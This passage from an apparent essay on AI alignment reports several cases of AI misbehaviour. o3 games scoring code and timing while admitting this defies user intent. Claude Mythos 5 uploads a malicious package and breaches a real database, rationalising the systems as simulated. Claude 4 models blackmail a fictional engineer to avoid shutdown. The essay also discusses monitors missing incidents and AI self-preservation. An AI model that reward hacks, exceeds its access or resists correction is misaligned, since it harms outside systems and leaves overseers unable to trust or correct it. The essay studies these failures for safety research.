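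In Barnett's summary, the MIRI researchers replied that their argument had always been about whether an AI would care about what people want. Soares had written that most of the problem is directing a powerful AI toward any goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports this account, since it repeated Soares's earlier point that a machine can understand its makers' intentions without adopting them. As an example, it noted that people don't give up contraceptives when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

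But the same agenda described writing out those intentions for a machine as "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. MIRI therefore seems to have considered both problems hard, and language models have made one of them easier. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

Barnett asked only for judgement as good as an ordinary person's, and thought a much higher standard unreasonable. That may be enough for checking a typical van scheme. An agent that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score needs a scoring function that is also right about very strange plans, which ordinary people seldom have to judge.

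Elsewhere, Barnett considered whether GPT-4 predicts human morality without caring about it. Barnett thought it more plausible that the model's good behaviour generalises well, but granted that this wouldn't guarantee the same for AIs smarter than people. The satisfaction predictor relies only on the strongest part of Barnett's argument, because a predictor doesn't have to care about anything. An agent still has to act on the predictions, and researchers can test whether it does by comparing what models say about an action with what they do.

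### Models that act against their own judgement

METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program skipped the calculation, returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed extremely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating matched what users wanted.

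In one large set of tasks, an earlier version of o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs. It cheated far more often in a second set, where it could see the whole scoring program, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. For another task, METR tried adding instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

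| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 14 |

Differences of two or three runs could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. METR could not rule out that o3 would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

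The result is more encouraging for a compulsory check. METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan. Software could ask o3 the same question before carrying out the plan, and stop if the answer was "no". That check would have caught the cheating in all ten cases. However, ten out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, and the check would miss any cheating that o3 considered legitimate.

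Models released since then also cheat. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks in an early version of one test, and that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which gave o3 different assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grading program rewarded, and this preference grew as training progressed.

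Anthropic described a case with more serious consequences in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise, and its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

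During the exercise, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make this conclusion clearer to the working model, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had seen a milder example in Claude Fable 5, which called price-fixing unethical but later found reasons to take part in it during a business test.

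Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A compulsory question about permission might therefore have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

An agent that has spent weeks planning the vans might similarly dismiss a forecast of missed calls as a survey error, while a fresh copy that saw only the call records would recommend more operators. Developers should therefore give the filter the original records instead of relying on the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The security classifiers Anthropic uses with Claude Fable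 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise based on the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but reduced it by adding more alignment exercises to the models' reinforcement learning.

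### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training used chats, but in the blackmail test the model could also use tools and act. They tried several kinds of extra training data and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

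| Extra training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

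The last row is some of the best evidence for Dearnaley's suspicion. Claude only discusses a user's dilemma in the advice data, but it had to act itself in the tests. Training it to give good advice therefore also improved its behaviour, and this took far less data than training on examples that resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

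When the researchers selected examples with the reward model they used for RLHF, training worked even less well than the training behind the 15 per cent result in the table. They think the reward model was bad at recognising good behaviour in situations where an AI could act. A satisfaction predictor used as a reward might have the same problem. It could accurately predict how residents rate vans and still give the wrong score to an agent that reads their emails to find out.

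Training on situations similar to a test can also make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Developers who test an agent's restraint should therefore keep some kinds of temptation out of training.

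Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a company that it had correctly identified as real.

### How far the training carries over

A model may also learn how AIs are supposed to behave from training documents about them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's early training improved its behaviour, and that the effect survived later training. OpenAI tried some of the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini, and reported weaker results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026).

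OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved badly. A third copy read neither set. All three then learned to solve reasoning problems, including mathematics and coding, through reinforcement learning, but received no safety training. The differences between them faded as the tests became less like the documents:

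- On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst.
- In most chat tests, the two copies that had read documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third.
- In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

On one chat test, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggested that either kind of document might draw the model's attention to alignment. The experiment used only one collection of documents, so other kinds might work better.

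The missing safety training may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different guidelines. The documents may therefore mainly affect what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI gave its models no such alignment training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's behaviour by training it on stories about good AIs, followed only by general chat training.

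OpenAI had more success with a reward. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was rewarded in training for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields outside its training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. According to the news site The Decoder, the model's scores on health tests improved even without health or science data in the training. This supports using a training reward for the agent, provided the reward measures good conduct as well as residents' satisfaction.

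A reward for one value can also change how a model treats others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained versions of four language models on individual values and tested how each version treated 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. If a model acts on a value in a share $a$ of the test cases before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

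$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent puts patients' safety first in 60 per cent of cases. If training it to be punctual raises this to 70 per cent, the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent, and $G$ is 0.25. If the training instead lowers it to 45 per cent, $G$ is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the models' internal activity as they applied the values, and reached a correlation of 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A council can't tell by reading "be punctual" and "protect patients" how training on one will affect the other, so developers have to test the finished agent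 on both.

The combination of values matters too. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model on different sets of six values, then inserted replies that violated those values into each version's conversations. Versions with more similar internal activity for their six values were more likely to return to those values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43).

### The basin of attraction

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same resting place, like the points in a bowl from which a marble rolls to the bottom. For about a decade, researchers had argued that value learners have such a basin around human values, because one that starts close enough will use what it learns to correct its remaining mistakes. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), Dearnaley extended the claim to any sufficiently capable AI whose goals are roughly right, even if nobody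 designed it as a value learner.

The argument is that such an AI can work out that fallible people built it, that its goals probably contain mistakes, and that its makers would want them fixed. If it cares what they want, it should help fix those mistakes. An AI that only tries to do what people mean might invent value learning itself, or read about it, and ask whether it should start using it.

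Dearnaley set out three requirements in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024):

1. The AI must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing after each change until no important mistakes remain.
2. It must direct the changes towards what people want. For this, it has to understand that people want it to be aligned, and it has to care.
3. The changes must bring it closer to human values overall, without taking it out of the basin along the way. Dearnaley considers this a large research project in AI engineering and the study of people, which the AI and humans would have to complete together.

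Making an agent willing to change its goal is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent's goal is to shorten waiting times, and it considers a new goal that also values the friendships people form on the bus. If it judges the change by its present goal, the change is a loss because waits would get longer, but if it judges by the new goal, the change is a gain. The agent knows both answers in advance, so neither helps it decide.

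Dearnaley's solution is to treat the choice as a question about evidence. The agent should ask which goal is closer to what people would want if they knew more and had more time to think, then apply approximate Bayesian reasoning. Let $F$ be the theory that residents value friendships on the bus, $W$ the theory that they care only about waiting times, and $E$ a survey result. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid W)}$$

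If the agent starts by giving $F$ a probability of 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose four independent surveys each give a result three times as likely if $F$ is true as if it is false. The odds become 81 to 9, so the agent now gives $F$ a probability of 90 per cent. It has corrected a large initial mistake without anyone rewriting its goal.

Dearnaley argued that too much self-interest can put an AI outside the basin. An AI trained on human writing may pick up a human desire to preserve itself. If that desire is weak, the AI may accept that it is a design flaw and agree to its removal, but if it is strong, the AI may understand the whole argument and still refuse to change. A deceptive AI could lie about which it would do, so Dearnaley suggested testing whether the AI, while still safely contained, lets developers reduce its self-interest.

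Dearnaley's own evidence was a conversation in which GPT-4 gave reassuring answers about how an AI should treat mistakes in its goals. Dearnaley suggested in the first essay that GPT-4 was already inside the basin, and in the second, later the same month, judged it close but perhaps not quite inside. METR's experience with o3 shows that such answers are weak evidence, since o3 could also give the right answer and still cheated.

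A single bad update could end the process, because an AI that no longer accepts the need for correction will stop looking for mistakes. If each update had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing this, the chance that at least one of 30 updates did would be about 45 per cent. People would have to test each new version before it replaced the old one, and be able to restore the old one if needed.

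### When the rules for learning are wrong

The Bayesian argument assumes that the agent knows how to interpret the evidence. Suppose it believes that residents who praise the bus mostly want to embarrass the council. It might then treat each of the four surveys as three times *less* likely under $F$. Its belief in $F$ would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and further surveys would make it more certain of the wrong answer. Unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's objection about fully updated machines, which had never considered the right theory, this agent considers it and rejects it because it misreads the evidence.

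Such an agent may still have a basin of attraction, but the bottom is in the wrong place. Suppose each round of learning halves the agent's error, measured in rating points, while a flaw in its survey method adds 0.3:

$$e_{\text{new}}=0.5\,e_{\text{old}}+0.3$$

| Round | Agent that starts far off | Agent that starts close |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
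| 3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| After many rounds | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Learning improves the agent that starts far from human values, but it makes the one that starts close worse. Starting close is therefore not enough. The rules for learning must also be right, or the agent must be able to find and correct mistakes in them.

Bensinger, in an essay that Barnett quotes, raised a similar objection to the older idea of telling an AI to adopt good values once it was intelligent enough to understand them. He argued that programmers would still have to write this instruction in code, and that the AI would follow the code rather than what they meant. Language models weaken this objection because they can already describe much of what people mean by good values.

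But the model also has to use this knowledge when it judges its own goals, and it may fail to. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much better at recognising real systems than the copy that was trying to complete the task. A value learner could likewise be good at judging surveys in general, yet find reasons to dismiss the ones that count against its own plan. Dearnaley's first two requirements would then not be met, even though the model understood the argument for both. Developers could reduce this risk by having a separate copy judge the evidence without telling it which conclusion the agent prefers.

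### Evidence against an error that everyone shares

In a comment on the requirements, Dearnaley suggested building several machines of similar ability that could shut each other down if one malfunctioned. The machines should share no weakness in their hardware, design or training data. This is difficult because developers train most language models on much of the same human writing. Liu and colleagues compared how models from two families, Olmo and Qwen, internally represented the 66 values. The patterns of similarity between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across the models. This is a reason not to treat agreement between the models as independent confirmation, though it doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes.

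People can share the error too. Suppose the council surveys van passengers by phone. It mainly reaches the 320 who can manage the phone line, and their mean rating is 6.5. It misses the other 80, who would give a 2. The council, the agent and the predictor now all overestimate how much residents like the vans. Repeating the phone survey every month only makes them more confident. Someone has to knock on doors to discover that the mean for all 400 is 5.6.

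The council therefore needs evidence from a source that doesn't depend on the shared belief, and that would look different if the belief were false. The hospital's record of missed dialysis appointments is a good example because it doesn't depend on whether anyone answers the phone. The council should choose such records before it sees the results, so that neither officials nor the agent can dismiss them afterwards.

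Dearnaley also points out that people often recognise their own mistakes later, and a value learner could learn from these cases. Such cases are less useful for a mistake that nobody has recognised yet, especially one about values. The town can't use hospital records to decide whether it should mind that the evening choir has closed. The council could ask former members what they miss, and invite people from a town that still has a choir to argue for keeping one. Some residents might change their minds, but the council would still have to judge whether they had learned something or the visitors had just been persuasive.
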